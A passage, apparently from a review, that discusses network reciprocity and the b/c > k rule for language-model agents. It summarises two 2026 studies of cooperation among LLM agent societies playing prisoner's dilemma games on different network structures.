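With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, average cooperation is 40 per cent, however many neighbours each agent has and whether they are fixed or reshuffled. The benefit and cost matter only if they change p or q, for instance through the wording of the prompt. A regular network can change the average only if agents respond less uniformly, such as by ignoring one defector but not three, or by taking their own last move into account. Llama 4's responses were not linear, so a network could still affect its behaviour, but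 not for the reason behind b/c > k.

*Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) adds the missing competition. Its 40 agents adjust their chance of cooperating by copying neighbours based on a comparison of payoffs, learning from their own payoffs and taking a language model's advice. Cooperation peaked at 80 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when the language model alone decided. It recovered within eight steps after the researchers forced 15 per cent of agents to defect. But the language-model-only version lacked both copying and learning from one's own payoffs, so copying may not explain the difference. The study used small-world, scale-free and random networks, with no well-mixed baseline.

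*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) comes closer to the evolutionary models and includes a complete graph. The strategies of its 50 GPT-4o agents are prompts written in English, French or Hindi, which replicate and mutate over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network, but it was highest on scale-free networks and swung widely on the complete graph and the star. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could reciprocate, so the survival of cooperation on the complete graph does not contradict the standard result for well-mixed populations.
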